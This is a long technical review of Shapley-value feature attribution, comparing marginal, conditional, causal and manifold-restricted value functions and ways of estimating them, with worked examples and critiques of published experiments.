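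The remedies also have drawbacks. Hooker and Mentch recommend shuffling a feature only among values that are plausible given the others, or retraining the model after removing or shuffling it. Both reduce the importance assigned to correlated features, because one can stand in for another. In bicycle rental data, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining. This doesn't mean that temperature has no effect on rentals or that the original model ignored it. Every remedy also requires further modelling, or "at least one more model", as Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) put it in the subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeat the objection to free shuffling in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and propose restricted alternatives.

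Supporters of marginal values can reply, as with the failing sensor, that deployed models do receive unusual inputs. A clerk may record a man as pregnant by mistake, and the hospital would want to know what the model does then. That's a fair concern, but marginal credits are a poor substitute for running the model on records with likely mistakes. In the example, half of the runs with only pregnancy known describe pregnant men because half the population is male, regardless of how often clerks make errors. Those runs then affect the explanation of a woman whose record is correct.

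### Explanations with a known answer

Frye and colleagues argue that marginal values can give incorrect explanations, hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes, and become unintelligible when there are many features. They test the first claim on an artificial problem in which they know why each case is unusual.

Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. Every point has a hidden value of 0 or 1. For 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of that value. For the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value, so an outlier with a hidden value of 0 has five features near 1 and fifteen near 0. They repeated this with different amounts of noise and trained an isolation forest (a tree-based outlier detector) each time. It classified every point correctly in every case.

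An outlier is unusual because its first five features contradict the rest, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five got the five largest credits. By this standard, about a quarter of marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level. Frye and colleagues knew the distribution and could sample from it directly, so these results don't depend on how well anyone can estimate conditional values.

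Suppose we know only x₇, which is near 0, in the outlier just described. The marginal method fills in the other 19 features from a random row. In about half the rows they are all near 1, so x₇ differs from the rest and the detector flags the point. x₇ then gets credit for making the point an outlier, although it agrees with most of the features in the original point. Given x₇, the other features are probably near 0 too, so the conditional method fills them in accordingly and produces an ordinary point.

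Frye and colleagues attribute the errors to uncontrolled model behaviour off the data manifold, but in this example they seem to come from the marginal method itself. A point with one feature near 0 and nineteen near 1 is an outlier, and the detector is right to flag it. The marginal method created that outlier by combining features from different points, so a perfect detector would give the same result. The experiment therefore doesn't really test whether models misbehave on unfamiliar inputs, but it does illustrate that marginal credits can answer the wrong question even when the model behaves well everywhere. Someone asking why this point was flagged wants to know which of its features clash with each other, not which would clash with another point's features.

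The same problem affects scores for whole models. Frye and colleagues compute Shapley values for the probability that a model gives to the correct class, then average them over the data. These global values divide among the features the model's accuracy above what the class sizes alone would give. They trained a neural network to use eight measurements, including four weights and three lengths, to tell whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, was older than the median age. One measurement got a large negative marginal value, as if the network would be more accurate without it, while the conditional values stayed positive.

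They reproduce this effect in a model that predicts death from two features, which can be thought of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment. Severe cases get more treatment, so treatment goes with higher mortality overall, but among equally ill patients it goes with slightly lower mortality. Knowing only that a patient received intensive treatment therefore helps to predict death, so treatment has a positive conditional value. Its marginal value is negative because the marginal method gives too much weight to rare pairings, such as intensive treatment for a mild illness. These values are supposed to divide up the model's accuracy on real patients, and for that purpose the negative number is misleading, even though a causal reader might say it has the right sign.

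### Sensitive attributes and the information they carry

For the second charge, Frye and colleagues used records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network on 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it was right 85% of the time. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network was just as accurate, and its predictions matched the old one's for 98.5% of people. The global marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values for the two networks were similar.

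As the functions f, g and h showed earlier, two models can agree on all real data and still receive different marginal explanations. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal values can conceal a bias that is still present in the predictions. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) also objects that explanations that aim to be "true to the model" separate a model from the setting in which people use it, which is particularly unhelpful for assessing its effects on real populations.

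The zero is accurate in the narrow sense that the second network no longer responds to the field for sex. How much bias survived is still somewhat uncertain, because the two networks disagree on 1.5% of people, or more than 700 in a dataset of this size, and these could include many of the people for whom sex had made the difference. Directly comparing the predictions for men and women would be a better test of this than either kind of Shapley value.

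Conditional values are easiest to interpret when the model is very good. If f(x) matches the true probability of an outcome y given all the features, then the conditional v(S) is the true probability of y given only the features in S. A feature gets credit to the extent that learning it helps to predict the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey of drug use. They trained a random forest to predict, from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs, whether people had taken LSD, and computed its global conditional values. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features. Shapley values computed with the accuracy of these forests as the value function agreed with the first forest's conditional values.

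They present this as a point in favour of conditional values, and it is one for somebody who wants to know which features are informative. But it also supports the main complaint against conditional values, because if the credits for one forest match those from 1,024 others, a reader can learn little from them about how that forest works or which features it ignores. Frye and colleagues accept this, since they want credits to reflect the information in a feature rather than its place in the model's formula. Sarpong and Commey similarly describe conditional values as the natural measure of predictive importance, and marginal values as the natural choice for debugging.

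A harder problem for the information view is that the credits depend on which correlated features the analyst lists. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* shows this by adding a copy of an existing feature. Suppose A and B are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 only when both are 1. At the input (1, 1), the output exceeds its average by 3/4, and each feature gets a credit of 3/8.

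Adding a third feature, C, that always equals B changes the conditional values, even though the model's outputs and the facts about the data stay the same. C is as informative as B, so whichever of the two comes second adds nothing. Averaging over the six orders gives A 5/12, and B and C 1/6 each. A and B had equal credit before C was added, but now A has two and a half times as much as B. If B is a sensitive attribute and C a harmless-looking proxy, two auditors could report quite different figures for the same model, depending on whether they included C. Marginal values avoid this here if the model uses B and ignores C, because C gets zero and A and B keep their 3/8 each.

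Aas and colleagues suggest grouping correlated features and adding up their credits. This makes the results easier to read but doesn't fully solve the problem, because B and C together get 1/3 rather than the 3/8 that B had alone. Treating the pair as a single player from the start would restore the 3/8, but the analyst must then decide how strongly two features need to be correlated before they count as one. That decision is easy for exact copies but not for features like income, education and postcode, which are correlated but not identical.

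### Credits for hundreds of pixels

Frye and colleagues' third objection to the marginal method concerns data with many features. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits with 98% accuracy and treated each pixel as a player. Most coalitions leave many pixels unknown, so the marginal method produces the scattered fragments described earlier, and there is no reason to expect the network to give sensible outputs for them.

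For randomly chosen digits, the conditional credits followed the pen strokes and picked out a few informative blank areas. The marginal credits were fainter and spread over much of the image, although both sets had to add up to the same total. Frye and colleagues also measured a pixel's average contribution to coalitions of different sizes. The marginal credits came mainly from very large coalitions, in which only a few pixels were taken from other images and the network could still recognise the digit. The conditional credits drew on much smaller coalitions, because a few known pixels already narrow down what the rest of a digit looks like.

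They also measured how far v(S) was from the network's output on the complete image. The mean squared error was 0.0448 for the marginal method and 0.0121 for the better of their two conditional estimators. The difference is large, but the conditional expectation minimises this error by definition. Frye and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. A clear outline of a digit is easier to read than a grey smear, but filling the gaps with plausible pen strokes could produce such an outline partly because digits are made of strokes, whatever the network relies on. The finding about coalition size is more persuasive, because it shows that for most coalitions the marginal method gave the network images it couldn't interpret.

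## Choosing by purpose, and value functions between the two

Supporters of marginal values want to know how a program uses its inputs, while supporters of conditional values want to know what each feature reveals about the output. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that both aims are reasonable and that neither value function is right in general. They recommend marginal values, which are "true to the model", for explaining a particular model, and conditional values, which are "true to the data", for using a model to learn about the world. However, they call being true to the model the best choice for most applications of explainable AI.

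They support this with three studies, all using linear models. They had found a way to calculate conditional values for these models, assuming the features follow a joint normal distribution.

### Three studies and their yardsticks

Chen and colleagues predicted whether a person would die within five years, using records of 25,535 people from an American health survey. Their model was a linear function of age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and they deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). BMI's marginal value was zero for everyone, but its conditional values were not, and the other features received less credit as a result. When they computed conditional values for only the four features in the model, the results were close to the marginal ones.

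As with the unused features in the diabetes data, this follows from the definitions and isn't really a test of either method. Chen and colleagues think such credits could help detect proxies for a sensitive feature removed from a model, but they note that an analyst could also find the proxies by looking at the correlations directly.

When a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant may want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. For each ranking, they replaced up to ten features, one at a time, with their average values. After each replacement they recorded the predicted log odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The log odds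 fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

This result was almost inevitable. In a logistic regression the log odds are a linear function of the features, so the marginal credit is exactly what the test measures, as in Janzing and colleagues' experiments. Changing the features in order of marginal credit, highest first, is therefore the best possible strategy. Chen and colleagues explain their result in much the same way.

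The conditional ranking can be worse because it can start with a feature that does nothing. In the earlier model f = 0·x₁ + 2·x₂, with a correlation of 0.8 and the input (1.5, 1), the conditional credits are 1.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂. An applicant who followed them would begin by changing x₁, which the model ignores. The experiment shows that this kind of mistake matters a lot on real loan data, which we couldn't establish from the algebra alone.

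Either ranking may still be poor advice. The test changes one field and holds the others fixed, as the marginal method does, but an applicant who pays off a debt may change several fields at once. The link between credit and advice also depends on the model being linear. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, gives an example with a single feature, where marginal and conditional values are the same. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a credit of +2. That output is the maximum, so any change to x would lower it, although the positive credit might suggest that a higher x would raise it further.

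For the "true to the data" case, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The gene measurements were real, but the researchers simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Then they ranked the genes by the average magnitude of their Shapley values, once using marginal values and once using conditional values. At every cutoff, the top of the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the top of the marginal ranking. Both did better than a random ranking, which would include about four of the 40 in every hundred genes.

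This is a fairer test than the loan study, because the correct answer is a list of genes and doesn't come from either definition. The conditional method could have done worse here, since spreading credit to correlated genes helps when the Lasso has kept the wrong gene from a correlated group but can hurt when it has kept the right one.

The choice of a Lasso still gave conditional values a considerable advantage. When several genes are correlated, a Lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest, and a dropped gene has a marginal value of exactly zero even if it is one of the 40 true genes. Chen and colleagues checked this by training an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients and tends to share weight among correlated features. Marginal values recovered more of the true genes from the Elastic Net than from the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values did with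 the Lasso. Biologists already preferred the Elastic Net for this kind of work. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

Much of the conditional method's success therefore came from making up for a weakness of the Lasso. Chen and colleagues don't report conditional values for the Elastic Net, so it is unclear whether they would add anything there. The phrase "true to the data" is also imprecise. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments wants the ones that affect the drug response, but a conditional value also credits genes that merely correlate with those.

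Still, choosing by purpose is sensible advice, and it explains why each side finds the other's experiments unconvincing. Sarpong and Commey reach a similar position through axioms. They think the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually badly posed, since the answer depends on which axioms one prefers, and they want researchers to report their value function along with their results. Chen and colleagues also hope to avoid the choice by rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which marginal and conditional Shapley values agree, though finding such factors is itself a hard problem.

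### Doubts about both choices

Kumar and colleagues had drawn a bleaker conclusion from the same disagreement, calling the choice of value function a catch-22. Conditional values require further modelling and raise the problem of redundant features, while marginal values involve out-of-distribution inputs. Analysts often add features calculated from others, which can make such inputs unavoidable. If x₃ = x₁x₂, for example, replacing x₃ with a random value while keeping x₁ and x₂ almost always breaks that equation.

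Chen and colleagues reply that having two approaches isn't a flaw in Shapley values, because each is meaningful in its own context. This answers the catch-22 well, at least for people who know what they want. But Kumar and colleagues have other objections that apply even when the features are independent and both approaches give the same values.

When a model multiplies its features, Shapley values may not show which feature to change. Let f = x₁x₂, where the features are independent and average zero. If either feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so only the full coalition has any value and the features share it equally. At (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. This division is defensible because setting either feature to its average would reduce the output to zero. But raising x₂ by one unit would raise the output by 10, while raising x₁ by one unit would raise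 it by only 0.1, and the equal credits don't reflect that difference.

Kumar and colleagues blame this partly on the additivity axiom, since adding two games has no obvious meaning for an explanation. Without it, splitting the output equally among all the features that make any difference would satisfy the remaining axioms. That rule would be a poor choice for a linear model, but for products it gives the same answer as Shapley's.

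They also doubt that the values help people in practice. They cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who observed data scientists using SHAP and found that many misunderstood its output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite Weerts and colleagues (2019), who found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. These findings concern how people use the software, so a better value function might not change them.

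Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance, and that researchers should develop methods for specific uses. Chen and colleagues also start from the intended use, so the two groups are closer than they first appear. They differ over whether some kind of Shapley value will usually be the right tool. In the loan case it probably isn't, because an applicant would do better with a direct search for achievable changes that would get the loan approved. Kumar and colleagues point to existing methods for this.

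### Weighting outputs by the density of the data

Choosing by purpose doesn't help someone who wants to explain a particular model but doesn't care about its outputs for impossible inputs. A model's designer can even choose those outputs to make explanations misleading. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that relied only on a sensitive feature such as race for realistic inputs, but switched to harmless features for the artificial inputs that marginal methods create. The explanations gave race no credit, although it determined every decision about a real person.

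Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) define robustness to such tricks in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. Let p(x) be the probability density of the data, which is high where data points are common. Suppose two models satisfy |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|·p(x) ≤ ε for every x, so they can differ widely only where data are rare. If ε is 0.01, they can differ by as much as 1 at a point with a density of 0.01. A value function v is robust if, for some fixed number T, v(S) differs by at most Tε between any two such models.

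Baseline values fail this test because they ignore p. Conditional values fail it too, even though they average only over data that could occur. They use the conditional density p(x_S, x_rest)/p(x_S), so when the known values are rare, the denominator is tiny, and dividing by it gives full weight to rare inputs. For example, when the only known feature is an age of 105, the conditional method averages the model's outputs over people aged 105, about whom the training data contain very little.

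Yeh and colleagues avoid the division. Their joint baseline value function multiplies the model's output by the density:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) · p(x_S, b_rest)

Here b is the baseline, as before. If the combined input is very unlikely, p is close to zero, so the model's output there hardly matters. Another version averages over many baselines.

They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of properties including robustness, linearity in both f and p, and the requirement that v(S) depend only on inputs that share the known values x_S. The set also includes a weaker dummy property, under which a feature must get no credit if neither the model's output nor the density depends on it. A feature that the model ignores can therefore get credit for making the input more or less common.

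The method needs the density at only one point per coalition, and it can estimate this with a classifier trained to distinguish real inputs from inputs with some features replaced by the baseline. If the classifier gives an input a probability q of being real, the input's density is proportional to q/(1 − q). In an experiment with photographs, training this classifier took 74 seconds, while training a network to estimate conditional values took 2,976 seconds.

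The method's credits add up to f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b), so they divide a change in the product of output and density rather than the change in output that the method set out to explain. This matters in the earlier hospital model, which outputs 0.5 for a pregnant woman, 0.1 for anyone who isn't pregnant, and some arbitrary number c for a pregnant man. Take a man who isn't pregnant as the baseline. Such men are half the population, women who aren't pregnant are 45%, and pregnant women are 5%. With these shares as p, the baseline has a value of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and a pregnant woman has a value of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Pregnant men have a value of zero whatever c is, as intended. But because pregnant women are much rarer than men, pregnancy gets a credit of −0.035 even though it raises the model's output from 0.1 to 0.5.

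Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, make the same complaint with a more extreme example. Two independent features follow the standard normal distribution, and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model, so the product of the model and the density depends only on x₂. As a result, x₁ gets zero credit for every input, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

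Yeh and colleagues tested robustness on census data with an artificial effect of sex on income. They trained a neural network to predict income, then trained it further to reverse its dependence on sex, but only where the estimated density was low. The original and modified networks agreed on over 99% of test cases. The credit for sex became negative under baseline and marginal values, fell by more than half under two estimates of the conditional values, and fell only slightly under joint baseline values.

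The last result is largely due to the set-up, because the experiment altered the network only on inputs with low estimated density, and the joint baseline method gives such inputs little weight. One of the conditional results is also less damaging than it looks, because its estimator uses a separate network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs, and Yeh and colleagues tampered with that network instead of the model. An auditor who trained the estimator independently would not have that problem.

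Their photograph experiment shows a drawback of explaining the product of output and density instead of the output alone. They removed pixels in order of credit and measured how quickly the product and the output each fell, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. For the product, joint baseline values scored 0.207, baseline values 0.270 and conditional values 0.348. For the output alone, baseline values scored 0.504, joint baseline values 0.549 and conditional values 0.556. So the baseline and joint baseline methods each did best on the quantity they divide up. The density also falls so quickly as pixels disappear that Yeh and colleagues set v(S) to zero whenever less than 80% of the image was known, to save computation. For images, the credits therefore come almost entirely from coalitions in which most of the picture is present.

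### Discarding unrealistic inputs

Taufiq and colleagues keep the marginal method's random draws but discard the unrealistic ones. (Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier written the case for marginal values with Janzing.) They choose a region Z of input space that represents the data manifold and define

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

They call the resulting credits ManifoldShap. If the intervention applies to the program's input fields, as in Janzing's derivation, the formula becomes

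v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) · 1_Z] / P((x_S, X_rest) ∈ Z)

where 1_Z is 1 if the combined input lies in Z and 0 if it doesn't. To compute it, one takes rows from the data and overwrites the known features as usual. A classifier then decides which of the combined inputs look real, and one averages the model's outputs over those alone.

In the hospital example, Z contains everyone except pregnant men. When only the woman's sex is known, the method draws pregnancy status from the whole population, and all the resulting inputs are possible. When only her pregnancy is known, half the draws are pregnant men. The method discards these, and the remaining draws all give 0.5.

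| Value function | v, only sex known | v, only pregnancy known | Credit for sex | Credit for pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.12 | 0.25 + c/2 | 0.125 − c/4 | 0.255 + c/4 |
| Conditional | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Joint baseline | 0.045 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.035 |
| ManifoldShap | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |

The ManifoldShap credits don't depend on c, and unlike the joint baseline credits they still explain the model's output. They add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output within Z.

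The method is also robust by design. If a model changes by at most δ inside Z, no v(S) changes by more than δ, however much the model changes outside Z. Taufiq and colleagues prove that marginal, conditional and joint baseline values all lack this property. They also prove that no method with this property that averages the model's output over a distribution can use one closer to the marginal distribution than this method does.

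However, ManifoldShap doesn't always satisfy the dummy property. It is guaranteed to give an ignored feature zero credit only if Z is a box, with a separate range for each feature, so that one feature's value never affects which values of the others are allowed. Correlated data don't have that shape. Take Janzing and colleagues' example of two binary features that always equal each other, with f = x₁ and the input (1, 1). Once x₂ is known to be 1, the method discards every draw in which x₁ is 0, and the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. Each feature then gets a credit of 1/4, the same as the conditional result that Janzing and colleagues had offered as an objection.

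Taufiq and colleagues defend this with a second model, h, which equals f inside Z and zero outside. The two models give the same outputs on realistic inputs, but h depends on the feature that f ignores, because that feature helps determine whether an input lies in Z. They conclude that giving the feature zero credit would be misleading. The argument is consistent with their view that behaviour on the manifold characterises a model. But it means giving up the guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets zero credit, which attracts many people to marginal values.

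The size of Z controls the compromise. Z can include, for example, every point whose density exceeds a threshold. A low threshold makes Z large and keeps the credits close to the marginal ones, including their dependence on unusual inputs. Raising the threshold reduces that dependence but moves the credits further from the marginal ones. Z must also have some thickness, because if the data lie exactly on a surface, random combinations almost never land on it and v(S) is undefined.

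In their simulated experiment, two features, x₁ and x₂, have a correlation of 0.85, and the model outputs x₁. An altered version adds 5x₂ to the output, but only outside a region that contains 99.9% of the data. For the original model, x₂ got the larger credit at none of the 500 points under marginal values, 4% under ManifoldShap, about 20% under the many-baseline version of Yeh and colleagues' method, and over 30% under conditional values. For the altered model, x₂ got the larger credit at more than half the points under marginal values but only about 10% under ManifoldShap.

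They also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues on two real datasets, one of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and one of crime rates in American communities. Their classifier used only race for inputs inside Z and only two invented columns for inputs outside it. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people or communities and never ranked an invented column first. The other methods ranked an invented column first more often than they ranked race first.

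These experiments have the same kind of bias as earlier ones. Taufiq and colleagues measure errors against the marginal values of the original model, so conditional values can only do worse. They also made the invented columns correlate with race to expose that weakness, and used the same Z for the attack and the defence. A real attacker would draw the boundary somewhere else, perhaps inside the auditor's Z, and Taufiq and colleagues accept that changes there could alter the credits substantially. The comparison with marginal values still shows that discarding unrealistic inputs can stop this attack when the auditor has a good idea of what real data look like.

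### Using causal relations among real features

Janzing's derivation needs no causal model of the world because it concerns edits to a program's input fields. *Causal Shapley Values*, by Heskes and colleagues, is about changing the real features those fields describe. As Taufiq and colleagues explain, it uses the same formula, v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], but lets an intervention on one feature affect the features it causes. For example, making a person twelve years old would change whether they had a driving licence, but taking away their licence wouldn't change their age.

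The credits then depend on the direction of causation. In the earlier example, f = 0·x₁ + 2·x₂, the features have a correlation of 0.8 and the input is (1, 1). If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 1 raises the expected output to 1.6, which gives the conditional credits, (0.8, 1.2). If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₁ does not change x₂, which gives the marginal credits, (0, 2). The model and the data are identical in both cases, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge.

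Frye, Rowat and Feige's asymmetric Shapley values, as Kumar and colleagues describe them, keep the conditional value function but average only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. This drops Shapley's symmetry axiom. If x₁ causes x₂ in the same example, only one order remains and the credits are (1.6, 0.4). Most of the credit goes to x₁, which the model doesn't use, because x₁ comes before x₂ in the causal order. If x₂ causes x₁, the credits are (0, 2).

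This partly solves the problem of redundant features. In the earlier example, a model outputs 1 only when A and B are both 1, and C is a copy of B. If B is known to cause C, then C is always added after B and gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues say that A and B would also recover the credits they had before C was added, which were 3/8 each. But if the three permitted orders count equally, A gets 5/12 and B gets 1/3. Their main criticism, which holds either way, is that the credits are very sensitive to how much causal knowledge the analyst supplies, and two analysts may supply different amounts.

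*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) explains the real outcome Y rather than the model. Its first example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both carbohydrates and diabetes raise the glucose reading, but eating one breakfast has nothing to do with having diabetes. In the paper's simulation, the expected reading is 85 plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus another 40 if the patient has diabetes. The expected reading is therefore 129 for both a healthy patient with an intake of 110 and a diabetic patient with an intake of 10. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes. Ordinary conditional values therefore give a large breakfast negative credit, as if it protected against the disease.

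Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises when one conditions on a common effect of two things, here the glucose reading, and thereby creates an association between them. Martin and Haufe avoid it by observing the feature of interest but intervening on the others. When feature j joins coalition S, its contribution is

E[Y | X_j, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)]

and Shapley's weights average these contributions as usual. Setting the glucose reading by hand cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so it can't create an association between them. Breakfast gets zero credit, but the information about it still counts towards the credit for glucose, because a reading is more informative when one knows what the patient ate.

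In a second simulation, conditional values made a high BMI look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign. Martin and Haufe also analysed real measurements of eight proteins, using one of them, PKA, as the outcome. Another protein, PKC, got mixed or negative conditional credits when its level was high. Its cc-Shapley credits were slightly positive, which matches the association between PKC and PKA when the other proteins are ignored. The correct credits for these data are unknown, so this agreement is at most suggestive.

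But for someone auditing a model, the zero for breakfast would be wrong. The best possible predictor of diabetes in this simulation uses carbohydrate intake, and each extra unit lowers its predicted log odds by 0.16. *Causal Shapley Values* explains the model's output, so its negative credit for carbohydrates, which Martin and Haufe object to, matches how the model responds to them. The cc-Shapley credits also need not add up to the difference between a prediction and the average, because a feature is observed when its own contribution is calculated but set by intervention when later contributions are calculated.

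All of these methods need some knowledge of what causes what. Martin and Haufe require a full causal diagram with no hidden common causes, and they must fit two models for every combination of feature and context. They also assume that each variable has the same meaning throughout the dataset. They note that this is typically untrue of images, where a given pixel can show anything. The same is true of text, since the fourth word of one review has no fixed relation to the fourth word of another.

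## What conditional estimation costs and how accurate it is

Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, whichever value function is used. Conditional Shapley values also require the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, which differs from coalition to coalition.

A model with 10 features has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions. If v(S) is an average over 250 filled-in inputs, explaining one prediction takes 1,024 × 250 = 256,000 runs of the model. With 20 features, it takes about 262 million. The marginal method can use the same 250 background rows for every coalition and only change which columns it overwrites. With 10 features, the conditional method has to draw from 1,022 distributions, one for each coalition except the empty and full ones, and it first has to estimate them from a limited table of data.

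### Sampling the coalitions

Permutation sampling follows Shapley's own procedure. It draws a random order of the features, reveals them one at a time and records how much v changes at each step. One order gives one contribution for each of the n features and requires n + 1 evaluations of v. Averaging the contributions over many random orders gives an unbiased estimate, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

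Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression. As Jullum and colleagues explain, the Shapley values are the numbers φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_n that minimise

Σ over S of k(S) · [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{j∈S} φ_j ]²

where k(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ] and C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. In other words, they are the best additive approximation to v under these weights. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the credits to add up correctly. With 10 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.1, seventy times the weight of a coalition of five. Kernel SHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights, computes v for those alone and solves the regression. Each v(S) then helps to estimate every feature's credit.

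Including the complement of every coalition drawn, so that each feature is known in exactly half of the sample, improves the estimate with little extra computation. Jullum and colleagues report that this pairing, together with a correction to the weights, matched the accuracy of standard Kernel SHAP with 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine regression with random sampling. They compute v for a sample of coalitions and fit a simpler function g to the results, such as a set of boosted decision trees, whose Shapley values can be computed exactly. They then estimate the Shapley values of the remainder, v − g, from coalitions not used to fit g. Because Shapley values are additive, adding these estimates to the Shapley values of g gives estimates for v. The estimates are unbiased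 even if g fits badly, and when g fits well, little is left to estimate by sampling.

On eight datasets, with a budget of 40 coalitions per feature, the tree-based version's average squared error was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's and 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's. For datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, so that the correct values could be computed. This presumably helps a method that approximates v with trees, but the method also did very well on census data, where the model was a neural network. With very small budgets, Kernel SHAP was better because the trees had too few coalitions to learn from. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) uses new forms of the bootstrap (repeated resampling of the sample itself) to estimate how much the credits vary with the choice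 of coalitions.

Witter and colleagues tested their method with a single baseline input, so each v(S) took one run of the model and contained no error. For conditional values, using fewer coalitions also means estimating fewer distributions, but it doesn't correct errors in the estimates of v(S).

### Drawing the absent features

Some conditional estimators generate plausible values for the absent features, run the model on each completed input and average the outputs. They differ in how they generate those values. The earlier model f = 0·x₁ + 2·x₂, whose features have a correlation of 0.8, is a convenient test for them. When only x₁ = 1 is known, the correct conditional value is 1.6 and the marginal value is 0.

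Aas and colleagues' empirical method gives more weight to training rows whose values for the known features are closer to the input's, allowing for scale and correlation. It keeps the rows with the most weight, enough to make up, say, 95% of the total. Then it copies each kept row's values for the absent features into the input and takes a weighted average of the model's outputs.

The result depends on the bandwidth, h, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. In the test case, if we keep every row and have unlimited data, the weighted average of x₁ is 1/(1 + h²), not 1, because rows closer to the mean are more common. The estimate is therefore 1.6/(1 + h²). A bandwidth of 0.5 gives 1.28, and a very large one brings the estimate close to the marginal value, 0. A small bandwidth reduces this bias but leaves few rows to average, especially when many features are known.

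The Gaussian method assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution. Given x_S, the absent features then also follow a normal distribution, with

mean = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_rest,rest − Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ Σ_S,rest

Here μ contains the feature means, Σ contains their variances and covariances, and the subscripts mark the parts for known and absent features. In the test case, x₂ has mean 0.8 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. One estimate of μ and Σ gives all 1,022 distributions, so the conditional method takes almost no extra work if the assumption is true.

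Real features are often skewed. To handle this, a Gaussian copula converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, applies the formulas there and converts the draws back. This reproduces each feature's distribution but still assumes that the features depend on each other as normal variables do. Neither method can handle categories such as occupation unless the analyst first codes them as numbers.

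Generative methods learn the dependence between features from the data and can handle categorical features. One method grows a conditional inference tree for each coalition, which means 1,022 trees for 10 features. Each tree uses the known features to group training rows with similar values of the absent ones, and the method draws rows from the input's group. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates data, needs to be trained only once. It trains on rows with randomly hidden features and learns to generate the hidden values, so it can later fill in the absent features for any coalition.

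### Predicting the output directly

Analysts estimate the distribution of the absent features only to compute the model's average output, and regression can estimate that average directly. The analyst runs the model on the training rows, records its outputs and trains a second model to predict them from the known features alone.

To see why this works, fix a coalition S and the known values x_S, and let m = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the conditional value function. Suppose the second model predicts some number c. Its expected squared error is

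E[(f(X) − c)² | X_S = x_S] = E[(f(X) − m)² | X_S = x_S] + 2(m − c) · E[f(X) − m | X_S = x_S] + (m − c)²

The middle term is zero because m is the average of f(X) under the same condition. The first term is the variance of the output when only x_S is known, and it does not depend on c. The last term is smallest when c = m, so a model that minimises squared error learns the conditional value function. Minimising absolute error would give the median instead.

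Separate regression trains one such model for each coalition. Surrogate regression trains a single model, g(x_S, S), for all of them. For each training row it hides a random set of features, replaces them with a placeholder such as zero and adds a marker for each feature to show whether it is hidden. The marker lets g distinguish a hidden feature from a real zero. Averaging the squared error over rows and coalitions gives

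E[(f(X) − g(X_S, S))²] = E[Var(f(X) | X_S)] + E[(v(S) − g(X_S, S))²]

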